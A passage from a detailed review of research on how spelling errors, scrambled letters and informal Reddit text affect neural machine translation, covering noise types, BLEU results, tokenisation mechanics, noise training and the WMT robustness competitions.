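None of this work shows whether GPT-5.4 can recognize that Mexico and Peru are different countries. Zhu et al., Ioannou et al. and Zgreabăn et al. report no scores for any current frontier model on Breaking NLI or Naik et al.'s six tests, and Lappin's review cites none. The largest language model in the MERGE experiments has nine billion parameters and was released in 2024.

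A frontier model probably has the knowledge that BERT had in 2019, so a high score would add little, especially as the test items have been public since 2018 and may be in its training data. A low score would be hard to interpret. BERT learned SNLI's single-scene convention from its training pairs, but a model that answers from a prompt may not have learned it and so may label the saxophone and the electric guitar "neutral", whereas the failure in 2018 was to label such pairs "entailment".

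## How badly do spelling errors damage neural translation?

Heavy misspelling severely damaged the output of 2017's neural translation systems. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) put a keyboard typo in every word of a set of German sentences, and one system's BLEU score fell from 34.2 to 0.6. When they put real misspellings into 40 to 50% of the words, every system lost more than half of its score. Ordinary writing contains far fewer errors, so these are extreme cases. People can still read text with swapped letters in about 40% of its words, though more slowly.

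### Five kinds of noise

Four of the five kinds are synthetic noise, which a program can add to any text.

| Noise | What the program does | "noise" becomes | Words it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Swaps two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last in place | nosie | Four letters or more |
| Middle Random | Shuffles all letters except the first and last | nisoe | Four letters or more |
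| Fully Random | Shuffles all letters | iones | All |
| Keyboard | Replaces one letter with a neighbouring key | noide | All |

The program changes every word it can. In "The boy could not solve the problem so he asked for help", Swap changes five of the twelve words and Keyboard changes all twelve.

The fifth kind is natural noise. Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of sentences that people had misspelt, paired with translations, so they made a look-up table of real misspellings for each language. The French ones come from Wikipedia's edit history and are mostly wrong accents, confused homophones and wrong verb forms. The Czech ones come from essays by non-native speakers, and the German ones from both Wikipedia and language learners. They replaced every word that had an entry in the table with a misspelling, choosing at random if the table listed several.

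| | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the table | 65,156 | 1,344 | 6,036 |
| Misspellings per word | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Test words replaced | 41% | 40% | 51% |

The German table is tiny but covers 40% of the test text because it includes many common short words. The program replaces only 25% of German words longer than four letters.

The errors are therefore natural, but their number and position are not. Some errors produce another real word, such as the German "zieht" ("pulls") for "sieht" ("sees"). A system that translates "zieht" as "pulls" has translated the input correctly, but BLEU counts the word as wrong because the reference translation is based on the clean sentence.

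### Three systems and a set of TED talks

Belinkov and Bisk tested three systems that translate into English, each with a different way of representing words.

- **char2char** comes from Lee, Cho and Hofmann (2016), in *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation*. It treats the whole sentence as one string of characters and produces the translation character by character. Because such strings are six to eight times longer than the same sentence in words, it condenses every five characters into one vector.
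- **Nematus** uses subword tokenisation. *Nematus* (2017) presents it as a toolkit that had already produced top entries in translation competitions.
- **charCNN** computes one vector for each word from its letters and then works like a word-level system. Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015), in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models*, had introduced this way of building word vectors.

The test data are transcripts of TED talks, with about 800 sentences in French, 1,400 in German and 1,000 in Czech. Belinkov and Bisk trained charCNN on other TED talks but used existing versions of the other two systems, trained on different kinds of text. This gives charCNN an advantage, so it is safer to compare each system's noisy scores with its own clean score than with another system's.

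### The scores

| BLEU | Clean | Swap | Fully Random | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| German, charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| German, char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| German, Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
| Czech, charCNN | 26.0 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
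| Czech, Nematus | 29.7 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

On synthetic noise, the two character-based systems usually kept more of their clean score than Nematus did. On German text with Keyboard noise, charCNN kept 18% of its clean score and Nematus kept 2%. The advantage is less consistent on natural noise. On Czech text, all three systems kept between 39% and 44% of their clean scores, and Nematus scored highest both with and without the noise.

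Middle Random did about as much damage as Swap, although it shuffles more letters. French charCNN scored 9.7 with Middle Random and 10.5 with Swap, but all three Czech systems did slightly better with Middle Random.

One example gives an idea of what such low scores mean. A scrambled text that spread online in 2003 claims that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of the letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in the right place. Belinkov and Bisk showed a German version to a native speaker who didn't know the text, and the speaker translated it without difficulty. The three systems failed in different ways:

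- Nematus copied most of the scrambled German into its output, including "kenie Rlloe" for "keine Rolle" ("no role").
- char2char wrote "Cambridge Universtte is one of the most important features of the Cambridge Universtten" and then repeated itself.
- charCNN recognised that the sentence was about Cambridge University but continued with "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling".

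The copied German is probably the least harmful of the three outputs, because a user can tell that the translation failed. The other two contain fluent English that has little to do with the source.

### Does a spell checker help?

Belinkov and Bisk tested whether correcting misspellings before translation would undo the damage. They ran text containing natural noise through Google's spell checker, accepted its first suggestion for every error it detected, and translated the result with Google Translate.

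| Google Translate, BLEU | Clean | Natural noise | Natural noise, after spell checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell checking recovered 18% of the loss in French and 32% in German, but it made the Czech translations slightly worse. The checker often had only one suggestion for a French or German error, but for Czech errors it often listed many forms of the same word, and the first was frequently the wrong one for the sentence.

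Belinkov and Bisk conclude that existing tools could not easily deal with natural noise. That is fair for the tool as they used it, but accepting the first suggestion ignores the rest of the sentence, which a person would use to choose between several forms of a Czech word. A spell checker that only looks for words missing from its dictionary would also overlook errors like "zieht", which are in the dictionary.

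### How one swapped letter breaks a word

Nematus splits words into pieces using a method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from byte pair encoding, a data compression technique. The method starts with single letters, then repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in the training text and merges it into a new piece. After tens of thousands of merges, most words that occur often are a single piece, while rarer words consist of several.

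Sennrich and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny training text that contains only "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The program learns four merges, shown here with "·" for the end of a word:

1. r and · become r·
2. l and o become lo
3. lo and w become low
4. e and r· become er·

The tokeniser splits a new word by applying the same merges in the same order. The table shows how it splits "lower" and "lwoer", the same word with two letters swapped.

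| | lower | lwoer |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | l, o, w, e, r, · | l, w, o, e, r, · |
| After merge 1 | l, o, w, e, r· | l, w, o, e, r· |
| After merge 2 | lo, w, e, r· | l, w, o, e, r· |
| After merge 3 | low, e, r· | l, w, o, e, r· |
| After merge 4 | **low, er·** | **l, w, o, er·** |

"Lower" doesn't occur in the training text, but the tokeniser splits it into two useful pieces, "low" and "er". In the misspelling "lwoer", "l" no longer comes directly before "o", so the second merge can't apply. The third merge depends on the second, so "low", which carried most of the meaning, never forms.

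The translation network receives a vector for each piece. It has learned to use the vector for "low", but it gets vectors for "l", "w" and "o" instead, which carry very little information about the meaning. The new pieces can also be misleading. *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT* (Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith, 2017) gives an example in which the tokeniser splits "purchase" into "purcha" and "se". After scrambling, it produces "p", "cha" and "sure", and the last piece also represents the word "sure".

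This may also explain why Nematus copied so much German. Long runs of small pieces occur mostly in rare words. Sennrich and colleagues found that 21 of 100 sampled rare German words were names, which can often be translated correctly by copying. The network may therefore copy a scrambled word because it resembles an unfamiliar name, though neither paper tests this.

charCNN doesn't split words into pieces, but it too depends on letter order. It converts each letter into a vector *c* and slides 1,000 filters along the word, each six characters wide. A filter has one set of weights *h* for each of its six positions. With the filter starting at character *i*, its output is

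*f*(*i*) = tanh(*h*₁ · *c*ᵢ + *h*₂ · *c*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *h*₆ · *c*ᵢ₊₅ + *b*)

where *b* is a constant and the tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. The system keeps only the highest value that each filter reaches anywhere in the word. As Kim and colleagues explain, each filter in effect detects a particular sequence of letters.

Suppose one filter has learned to detect "lower" followed by the end of the word. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each character in the expected position add 1, let any other add 0, and let *b* be −5. The highest output for each spelling is then:

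| Input | Matching characters | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| lower | 6 | tanh(1) = 0.76 |
| lpwer (keyboard error) | 5 | tanh(0) = 0 |
| lwoer (swap) | 4 | tanh(−1) = −0.76 |

The same thing happens to many filters at once, and together they produce a word vector unlike any the rest of the network was trained on. char2char has filters of every width from one to eight characters. A swap hardly affects the narrowest ones, but char2char still lost more of its German score to Swap than charCNN did.

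The example suggests that Middle Random was no worse than Swap because a single swap already breaks the pattern, so further shuffling does little more damage. Middle Random may also leave some words unchanged, since randomly ordering the two middle letters of a four-letter word reproduces the original half the time unless the program prevents it.

In this example, a keyboard error disturbs the filter less than a swap does. But keyboard noise did more damage than swaps in French and German, probably because it also alters short words such as "not" and can change a word's first or last letter.

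Belinkov and Bisk also built a system that ignores letter order. It represents each word by the average of its letter vectors, which is the same for "lower" and "lwoer", so its scores were the same with or without scrambling, at 34.3 in French and 27.5 in German. This supports the explanation that order-dependent patterns cause the damage from scrambling. However, ignoring order lowered scores on clean text by seven or eight points. In Czech the system scored only 3.7, which Belinkov and Bisk suggest may be due to the language's complex word forms. Averaging also doesn't help when letters are wrong, and Keyboard noise reduced the French score to 4.3.

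### How the noise rate affects BLEU

BLEU falls quickly as the share of altered words rises, even if the errors do no harm to the rest of the sentence. To see why, suppose that each source word produces one word of the translation, that a share *r* of the source words contains an error, and that the system loses exactly those words. A sequence of *n* output words is then intact with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Since BLEU combines sequences of one to four words, the share of the score that remains is

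((1 − *r*)¹ · (1 − *r*)² · (1 − *r*)³ · (1 − *r*)⁴)^(1/4) = (1 − *r*)^2.5

| Words altered | 2% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU remaining | 95% | 77% | 49% | 28% | 0% |

These are only rough estimates, because real translation isn't word for word. With natural noise altering 40% of German words, the formula predicts that 28% of the score would remain. Nematus kept 31%, charCNN 40% and char2char 42%. The large falls in score therefore don't show that misspellings ruined the translation of the words around them. They may have done so in some sentences, while the systems translated some misspelt words correctly in others.

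For a writer who misspells one word in fifty, the formula predicts a loss of about 5%, or less than two points for a system that scores 34. The actual loss could be larger if errors affect neighbouring words, and Belinkov and Bisk report substantial drops even from small amounts of noise. But the fall from 34.2 to 0.6 occurred on text with an error in every word, so it is weak evidence of how much a few typos would damage the translation of an email.

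Heigold and colleagues measured the effect of milder noise earlier in 2017. They translated German news into English with two versions of a system, one with subword pieces as input and one with letters. Their noise rates are per character, so at a rate of 5%, about a quarter of six-letter words contain an error.

| BLEU | Subword input | Character input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| 5% of letters swapped with a neighbour | 19.8 | 25.0 |
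| 5% of letters replaced at random | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Every word scrambled, first and last letters fixed | 3.6 | 5.4 |

The formula predicts that altering a quarter of the words would leave about half of the score. The subword version kept 51% of its score after random replacements and 63% after swaps. The character version kept 71% and 81%, so it must have translated many of the misspelt words correctly. This comparison is fairer than Belinkov and Bisk's because both versions were trained on the same data.

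Heigold and colleagues also used a mixture in which half of the sentences were clean and the rest contained one of the three kinds of noise. The character version scored lower on it than the subword version (21.1 versus 21.9), although the character version had done better on each kind of noise separately. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy.

Much of the weakness came from training only on clean text. After Heigold and colleagues trained the character version further on their noisy mixture, it scored 29.2 with swaps, 27.1 with random replacements and 20.0 with scrambled words, while its score on clean text stayed at 30.6. Belinkov and Bisk also found large gains when the training and test errors were of the same kind.

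Some errors remove information that no training can restore. Heigold and colleagues put an English sentence about paying for a meal through Google Translate after character swaps had turned "on" into "no" and "$ 10.74" into "$ 1.074". The German output contained "nicht" ("not") where the original had "on". A reader can work out from the sentence that "no the menu" should be "on the menu", but not what the correct amount is.

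### What jumbled letters cost people

The well-known scrambled text that cites a Cambridge study overstates how easily people read words with shuffled letters. Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge knew of no such study there. The idea goes back to a 1976 thesis by Graham Rawlinson at the University of Nottingham, who reported that shuffling the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding.

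Davis points out that the scrambled text is unusually easy to read. Eight of the fifteen words in one sentence are unchanged, and most of these are short grammatical words that reveal the structure. Many of the scrambled words only swap neighbouring letters, and the content is predictable. He scrambled a news report by the same rule and got "the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet", which is much harder to recognise as "the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient". One easy text is therefore weak evidence that people could read all of Belinkov and Bisk's noisy sentences.

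*Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) measured how jumbled letters affect reading. Thirty students read eighty English sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. About 40% of the words had swapped letters.

| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
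| End | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, although half of them said that there were a few words they hadn't understood.

Swapping letters inside a word is almost the same as Belinkov and Bisk's Swap noise. These swaps slowed the students by 11%, while Swap noise lowered the translation systems' BLEU scores by 73% to 90%. The two percentages measure different things, since a reader can slow down and reread but the systems could not. Still, the students understood most of what they read, while the systems' translations lost most of their content.

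People find words with wrong letters harder to read than words with swapped letters. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced letters inside words ("pncblem"), tripled when the replacements were dissimilar ("prkylem"), and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced the beginning of the word ("fyoblem"). Comprehension suffered in nearly all of these conditions. Keyboard noise changes only one letter per word, so it should be easier to read than "prkylem", but it is probably harder than Swap for people too.

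People may cope with swapped letters partly because a jumbled word still resembles the original as a whole. *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex* (Agrawal, Hari and Arun, 2020) modelled word recognition by adding up the responses to individual letters and comparing the total with known words. The model could explain how people responded to jumbled words. Adding up letter responses keeps "lwoer" close to "lower", whereas a subword tokeniser turns them into sequences that share only their ending.

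This evidence doesn't show how well people would score on the noisy TED talks. Belinkov and Bisk asked one speaker to translate one sentence. Most of the psychological research concerns English, and German's many long compounds may be harder to unscramble. The lack of a human score matters most for Fully Random noise, which turns "noise" into "iones", because people might not do much better than the systems on it.

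## Does training on artificial errors protect against real ones?

Training a translation system on artificial spelling errors can partly protect it against real misspellings, but only if the errors include missing and extra letters. Belinkov and Bisk trained a system on scrambled and mistyped letters, and it hardly improved on real misspellings. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues also dropped and inserted letters, and their system regained between a fifth and a half of the BLEU points lost to heavy misspelling. The same training made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where slang, names and informal style cause more trouble than misspellings.

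### Training on one kind of error

Belinkov and Bisk's first remedy was meanChar, the system that averages a word's letter vectors and therefore ignores letter order. It still handled wrong letters poorly, so they also trained it on noisy text, with inconsistent results. Training on keyboard errors raised its French score on such errors from 4.3 to 29.8. In German, this raised the score only from 3.3 to 8.8 and lowered the score on clean text from 27.5 to 10.0. When about half of the training sentences had keyboard errors and the rest had scrambled letters, the score on keyboard errors was 22.4 in German but only 11.1 in French.

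This pattern may have arisen because some of the training runs failed. The noise itself can't explain it. MeanChar represents a scrambled sentence the same way as a clean one, so the mixture amounts to leaving half of the sentences clean, which should have made learning easier in French too.

Training charCNN on noisy text worked better. Belinkov and Bisk replaced the training set with a copy in which a program had altered every word it could, but left the English translations unchanged. They also made mixed sets, choosing one kind of noise at random for each sentence.

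| French charCNN, BLEU | Clean | Swap | Fully Random | Keyboard | Natural | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Fully Random | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 | 29.6 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 | 19.1 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 | 15.5 |
| Fully Random and Keyboard | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 | 35.5 |
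| Fully Random, Keyboard and Natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 35.7 |

(The average also includes Middle Random.)

Training on keyboard errors almost eliminated the problem they caused, but it barely changed the score on natural noise, which was 16.9 compared with 17.4 without any noise training. Training on severe scrambling also protected against mild scrambling. A system trained on Fully Random handled swaps, but one trained on swaps scored 2.7 on Fully Random.

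The score of 39.7 is surprisingly high for such severe noise, but it is possible because a word's letters usually identify it even in the wrong order, and charCNN can learn to ignore the order. A filter with the same weights at all six of its positions gives the same output however the letters under it are arranged. Belinkov and Bisk measured how much the weights varied across the six positions. They hardly varied in the system trained on Fully Random, so it had more or less become meanChar. The system trained on all three kinds of noise fell in between. Belinkov and Bisk suspect that some of its filters average while others detect patterns. That is plausible, but they averaged the measurements over all 1,000 filters, so the same result would appear if every filter did a little of both.

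The three-way mixture has the best average, but it leads the two-way mixture by only 0.2 points. Three of the six tests use scrambled text, so scrambling weighs heavily in the average. The gap between the two mixtures is much larger on natural noise, where the one that included natural errors scored 31.8 and the other 18.7. Even the model trained on the three-way mixture produced a translation of the scrambled Cambridge text that made only partial sense: "it doesn't matter which technology in a word is going to get the letters".

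### What real misspellings look like

To find out why artificial errors hadn't helped, Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the German misspellings by hand. In 34%, the writer had spelled the word by its sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" or "Tud" for "Tut". In another 32%, a letter was missing, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". The remaining third included wrong verb forms, inserted letters, and swapped letters, such as "Eltren" for "Eltern".

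None of the four synthetic noises adds or removes a letter, so a system trained on them never receives words of the wrong length during training, although many real misspellings are too long or too short. Forty examples are too few for exact percentages, but missing letters were clearly common among them.

Training on natural noise helped with natural noise, but the system may partly have memorised the misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk used the same look-up table for the training and test sets, and the German table contains only about 3,400 misspellings. With 37% of four million training words replaced, each misspelling appeared about 440 times on average. After this training, German charCNN scored 34.6 on natural noise, close to the ordinary system's 34.8 on clean text. The French table is much larger, so each misspelling appeared only about 12 times, and the French system recovered only 85%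 of its clean score. Repetition can't be the only factor, though, because each Czech misspelling appeared about 60 times and the Czech system recovered only 83%.

Belinkov and Bisk knew that the training and test sets shared some replacements. They checked whether this overlap had reduced the share of test words that were new to the system, and found about the same share with natural noise as with clean text. But this means the misspelt test words were about as familiar to the system as ordinary words, which is the concern. A better check would be to train on half of the listed misspellings and test on the other half. The synthetic results are stronger evidence of generalisation, because synthetic noise did increase the share of new words.

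Training on natural noise also lowered the French score on clean text from 42.5 to 28.8, probably because the program replaced every word that had an entry in the table. The system therefore almost never saw those words spelled correctly. Adding keyboard noise to the mixture raised the clean score to 38.5.

### A milder mixture

Karpukhin and colleagues left most of the training text intact. Their program keeps each word unchanged with a probability of 60%, and makes one of four changes with a probability of 10% each:

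- Deletion turns "whale" into "whle".
- Insertion turns it into "wxhale".
- Substitution puts in a random letter, giving "whalz".
- Swap turns it into "wahle".

The program draws new errors for each sentence on every pass through the data. The researchers used real misspellings only for testing. They argue that collecting real misspellings takes a lot of work for each language, and that people's mistakes vary too much between groups and periods to predict.

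They trained a Transformer, the type of network that was replacing recurrent ones, and had it build word vectors from letters as charCNN does. The test data were again TED talks containing real misspellings. Each cell below gives the BLEU scores without and with noise training, and the percentage of words altered.

| | Clean | Few errors | More errors | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 → 33.5 | 32.7 → 33.0 (2.4%) | 27.9 → 31.3 (9.7%) | 12.5 → 23.3 (39.4%) |
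| French | 39.6 → 39.9 | 37.3 → 38.5 (3.3%) | 30.5 → 34.1 (13.5%) | 11.5 → 19.4 (53.7%) |
| Czech | 27.5 → 27.1 | 26.6 → 26.5 (1.6%) | 24.3 → 24.9 (6.1%) | 16.6 → 18.9 (24.5%) |

At the maximum noise rate, noise training recovered 50% of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. Clean scores changed by less than a point, so this training avoids the large drop in clean scores that came with training on Belinkov and Bisk's natural noise.

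The results at low error rates matter more for ordinary use, and there the errors do little damage. With 2.4% of German words misspelt, the system without noise training lost only 1.5 points. It kept 96% of its score, close to the 94% that the formula (1 − *r*)^2.5 predicts if an error spoils only the word it occurs in. Noise training added 0.2 points at that rate but lowered the score on clean text by 0.7 points. Only French gained more than a point at the lowest rate. Noise training would therefore do little for a translation service whose users make few typos, but it could help a lot if they are very careless.

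### Why the two studies disagree

Karpukhin and colleagues tested the four types of error separately on the German text with the most misspellings. They first trained on one type at a time, altering 10% of the words, and then removed one type at a time from the full mixture.

| Change in BLEU | Added alone (from 12.5) | Removed from the mixture (from 23.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +4.9 | −8.4 |
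| Insertion | +2.5 | −4.5 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | −3.1 |
| Swap | +1.6 | −0.3 |

Deletion helped most in both experiments, and insertion came second. Without deletion, the mixture of the other three scored only 15.0. The trend was the same in French and Czech.

Karpukhin and colleagues think that deletion and insertion matter because they change the distances between letters. Consider a filter that detects "lower" followed by the end of the word. A keyboard error or a swap leaves most characters where the filter expects them. If "w" is missing, everything after it moves one place to the left, so the filter can match either the first two characters of "loer" or the last three, counting the end of the word as a character, but not both. A system trained on such words has to learn filters that tolerate shifted letters. Deletion noise may also help because real writers often leave letters out,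 so it resembles the test data.

The two studies differ in more than the types of error. Belinkov and Bisk altered every word they could, used one fixed noisy training set for each kind of noise, and trained a recurrent network, any of which could have made their training less effective. But the ablation by Karpukhin and colleagues suggests that the type of error matters most. Even with the newer network, new errors on every pass and 90% of words left clean, training on swaps alone gained only 1.6 points, and training on substitutions alone lowered the score. This agrees with Belinkov and Bisk's finding that swaps and keyboard errors don't prepare a system for real misspellings.

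The amount of noise probably matters too, although neither study tested it separately. The full mixture alters 40% of the training words and the single-type runs alter only 10%, so some of the full mixture's advantage may come from quantity rather than variety. Substitution didn't help on its own, yet removing it from the mixture lowered performance by 3.1 points.

### Reddit posts

In both studies, a program put the misspellings into edited transcripts. For *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig (2018) instead collected real comments from Reddit in English, French and Japanese. Professional translators translated the English comments into French and Japanese, and the French and Japanese comments into English.

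To find noisy comments, the researchers compared each one with a large body of standard text. An English or French comment had to contain at least one word missing from that text. It also had to contain at least one line that was less probable than 99% of the sentences in the standard text, according to a language model trained on that text. The researchers then removed the most extreme cases, such as pictures made of punctuation marks, and comments that were not noisy enough. The final test sets have about 1,000 sentences in each translation direction, and the English–French training data has 36,058 pairs.

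This procedure selects comments that differ from standard text for any reason, not only misspelling. A spell checker found 2.18 errors per 100 words in the English comments, ten times as many as in a standard news test set but far fewer than in Belinkov and Bisk's noisy TED talks. Besides misspellings, Michel and Neubig list dropped words, dialect, slang such as "tbh", words from other languages, Reddit jargon, emojis and masked swear words.

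Their baseline system scored 33.5 on English–French news and 21.8 on the Reddit comments. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the sentences differ, but the formula suggests that misspellings explain only a small part of the gap. With 2.18% of words misspelled, it predicts a loss of about 5%, so a system that coped perfectly with misspellings would score about 23.0 instead of 21.8.

One of the French examples contains no misspelling. "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?" means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" The system's translation described not knowing what was happening in the metro as "a serious matter". The problem is the colloquial word order and the idiom "faire la gueule", and training on scrambled letters would not teach a system either of them.

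Karpukhin and colleagues' noise training made little difference on MTNT. The English-to-French score fell from 21.1 to 20.6, and the French-to-English score rose from 23.6 to 24.1. They call this result preliminary because they tried only one noise mixture. They also note that many unusual spellings in MTNT aren't typing mistakes. "Catho" is a normal informal shortening of "catholique", and it differs from the full word by too many letters for one random change to produce it.

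This test could hardly have detected a benefit from noise training, so its null result doesn't show that the training fails on real misspellings. If misspellings lower English-to-French scores by about 1.2 points, and noise training recovers half of that loss as it did in German, the expected gain is 0.6 points. That is about the size of the changes that Karpukhin and colleagues saw in either direction.

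Training on actual Reddit comments helped much more. After one pass through MTNT's training pairs, Michel and Neubig's system gained 8.0 points from English to French and 7.0 points from French to English. It still mistranslated the sulking sentence as "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?" Michel and Neubig conclude that noisy text needs more than simple adaptation to a new kind of text. But their baseline was weak by design, and later systems improved greatly with fairly ordinary methods.

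### Cleaning the reference translations

MTNT's translators often reproduced the noise in the source text, which makes the dataset awkward to score. For example, one French comment begins with "REEEEEEEEEEEE", and its English reference begins with "REEEEEEE". A system that translates the comment into clean English loses BLEU points for omitting "REEEEEEE".

Bolding, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Ask Language Model to Clean Your Noisy Translation Data*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite noisy reference translations. They tried giving the model both the noisy source and the noisy reference, only the reference, or only the source, which it then had to translate. A separate program compared each result with the original sentence and requested a new version if their meanings differed too much. Using both the source and the reference worked best according to GPT-4 and to four of the researchers, who compared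 100 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. In the French references, this method reduced spelling and grammar errors from 7.1 to 0.6 per 100 words. The researchers call the new dataset C-MTNT.

They then trained systems on clean text plus a copy with altered letters in about 10% of the words. Scores rose even on the original MTNT, which seems to contradict Karpukhin and colleagues.

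| BLEU, without → with letter noise | Clean news | MTNT | C-MTNT (source and reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 29.2 → 29.9 | 23.1 → 25.0 | 25.3 → 28.3 |
| English to French | 30.3 → 33.1 | 20.1 → 22.4 | 19.7 → 22.1 |

From English to French, however, the gain on clean news was larger than the gain on either noisy test set, so the extra training didn't specifically help with noise. The system may simply have benefited from longer training, since it made a fixed number of passes over twice as many sentences. From French to English, the gain on MTNT was 1.2 points larger than on news, so the extra training may have helped modestly with noise in that direction.

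Bolding and colleagues argue that C-MTNT is the better test because noise training raises scores on it by a larger percentage. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that noise training makes systems better at noisy input and then prefers the test set that shows the largest improvement. Cleaning also changes what counts as a good translation. Someone reading a rude, excited comment may want the translation to keep that tone, but scoring against a clean reference penalises it.

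C-MTNT leaves MTNT's source sentences unchanged. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) notes that no cleaned versions of these sources exist, so the effect of the noise is hard to isolate. Researchers can't compare translations of the same comment with and without its errors, as they can with artificial noise.

### Two competitions

MTNT became the basis of a competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation. Eleven teams made 23 submissions, which the organisers tested on newly collected Reddit comments (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019, *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*). Naver Labs Europe had the highest BLEU score in all four translation directions, and professional translators also rated its output highest in three of them.

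Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, list the stages of their system.

| BLEU on the competition's test set | French to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 25.6 | 22.1 |
| Large Transformer, more and cleaner data | 40.9 | 37.0 |
| Plus MTNT training pairs and tags | 45.0 | 39.0 |
| Plus back-translation and misspellings | 47.0 | 41.0 |
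| Four systems combined | 47.9 | 41.4 |

About two thirds or more of the improvement came from a stronger general system, before the team adapted it to Reddit. The tags mark where each training sentence comes from, so that the system can learn Reddit's style without applying it everywhere. Back-translation creates extra training pairs by machine-translating text from the target language into the source language. It can teach a system recent names and informal phrases from text that nobody has translated.

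The team also added misspellings to the training data. These came from Reddit and a list of common errors such as "your" for "you're", so they were much more realistic than random letter changes. The table doesn't isolate their effect because the team added them together with back-translation. But Bérard and colleagues report that the misspellings, emoji placeholders and special treatment of capital letters had "little to no impact on BLEU scores". They explain that such problems are too rare to noticeably affect BLEU, and counted only five emojis and 36 unusually capitalised words in MTNT's original test set.

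The French references in the competition used typographic apostrophes and angle quotation marks, while the training data mostly used plain ones. Replacing the marks in the output to match the references also raised the English–French score by five points. This was a larger gain than the team got from any technique aimed at noise, although the change has nothing to do with understanding noisy text.

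BLEU can also miss improvements that readers would notice. Li and colleagues found that Naver's treatment of capitals clearly helped with all-caps words. For English-to-Japanese translation, the translators preferred NTT's system to Naver's, although Naver's had a higher BLEU score. NTT's output was more colloquial, which suits Reddit.

The other teams' results support the same conclusion as Naver's. A team from Carnegie Mellon University built a system that corrects noisy sentences before translating them, but its gains seemed to come from the additional training data rather than the correction step. A team from the German institute FOKUS dropped and doubled letters in its Japanese–English training data and came last in that direction, with 6.4 BLEU compared with 5.8 for the baseline. This is weak evidence against letter noise because the team also altered the English side, which may have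 taught the system to misspell its output.

The 2019 organisers suggested that future competitions should separate the effects of noise and unfamiliar text, and control the kind of noise. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the second competition, which still included both unfamiliar subjects and informal writing. It paired English with German and Japanese, and received 59 submissions from 11 teams. Some test sets were "zero-shot", meaning that teams got no training examples of the same kind, so they couldn't improve their scores by adapting to Reddit text as they had in 2019. People also checked the translations for "catastrophic errors", which may be too rare to affect an average score.

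### Bad translations in the training data

Researchers also use "noise" for faulty training pairs, which are a different problem. When Belinkov and Bisk misspelled a French sentence, its English translation stayed correct, so the system could still learn a correct translation from the pair. Text collected automatically from websites contains many pairs in which one sentence doesn't translate the other, and the system learns incorrect translations from them.

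In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) added such text to a clean German–English training set, doubling its size. The neural system fell from 27.2 to 17.3 BLEU, while an older phrase-based statistical system rose from 24.0 to 25.2.

They examined 200 of the added pairs by hand and considered only 23% acceptable. In 41%, the two sentences didn't match, and in another 23%, at least one was in the wrong language. To find out which faults caused the damage, they added each kind to the clean data separately, again doubling its size.

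| Change in BLEU | Neural | Statistical |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched sentences | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Source words in random order | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| French instead of English translations | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| German sentences copied as their own translations | −24.0 | −2.9 |

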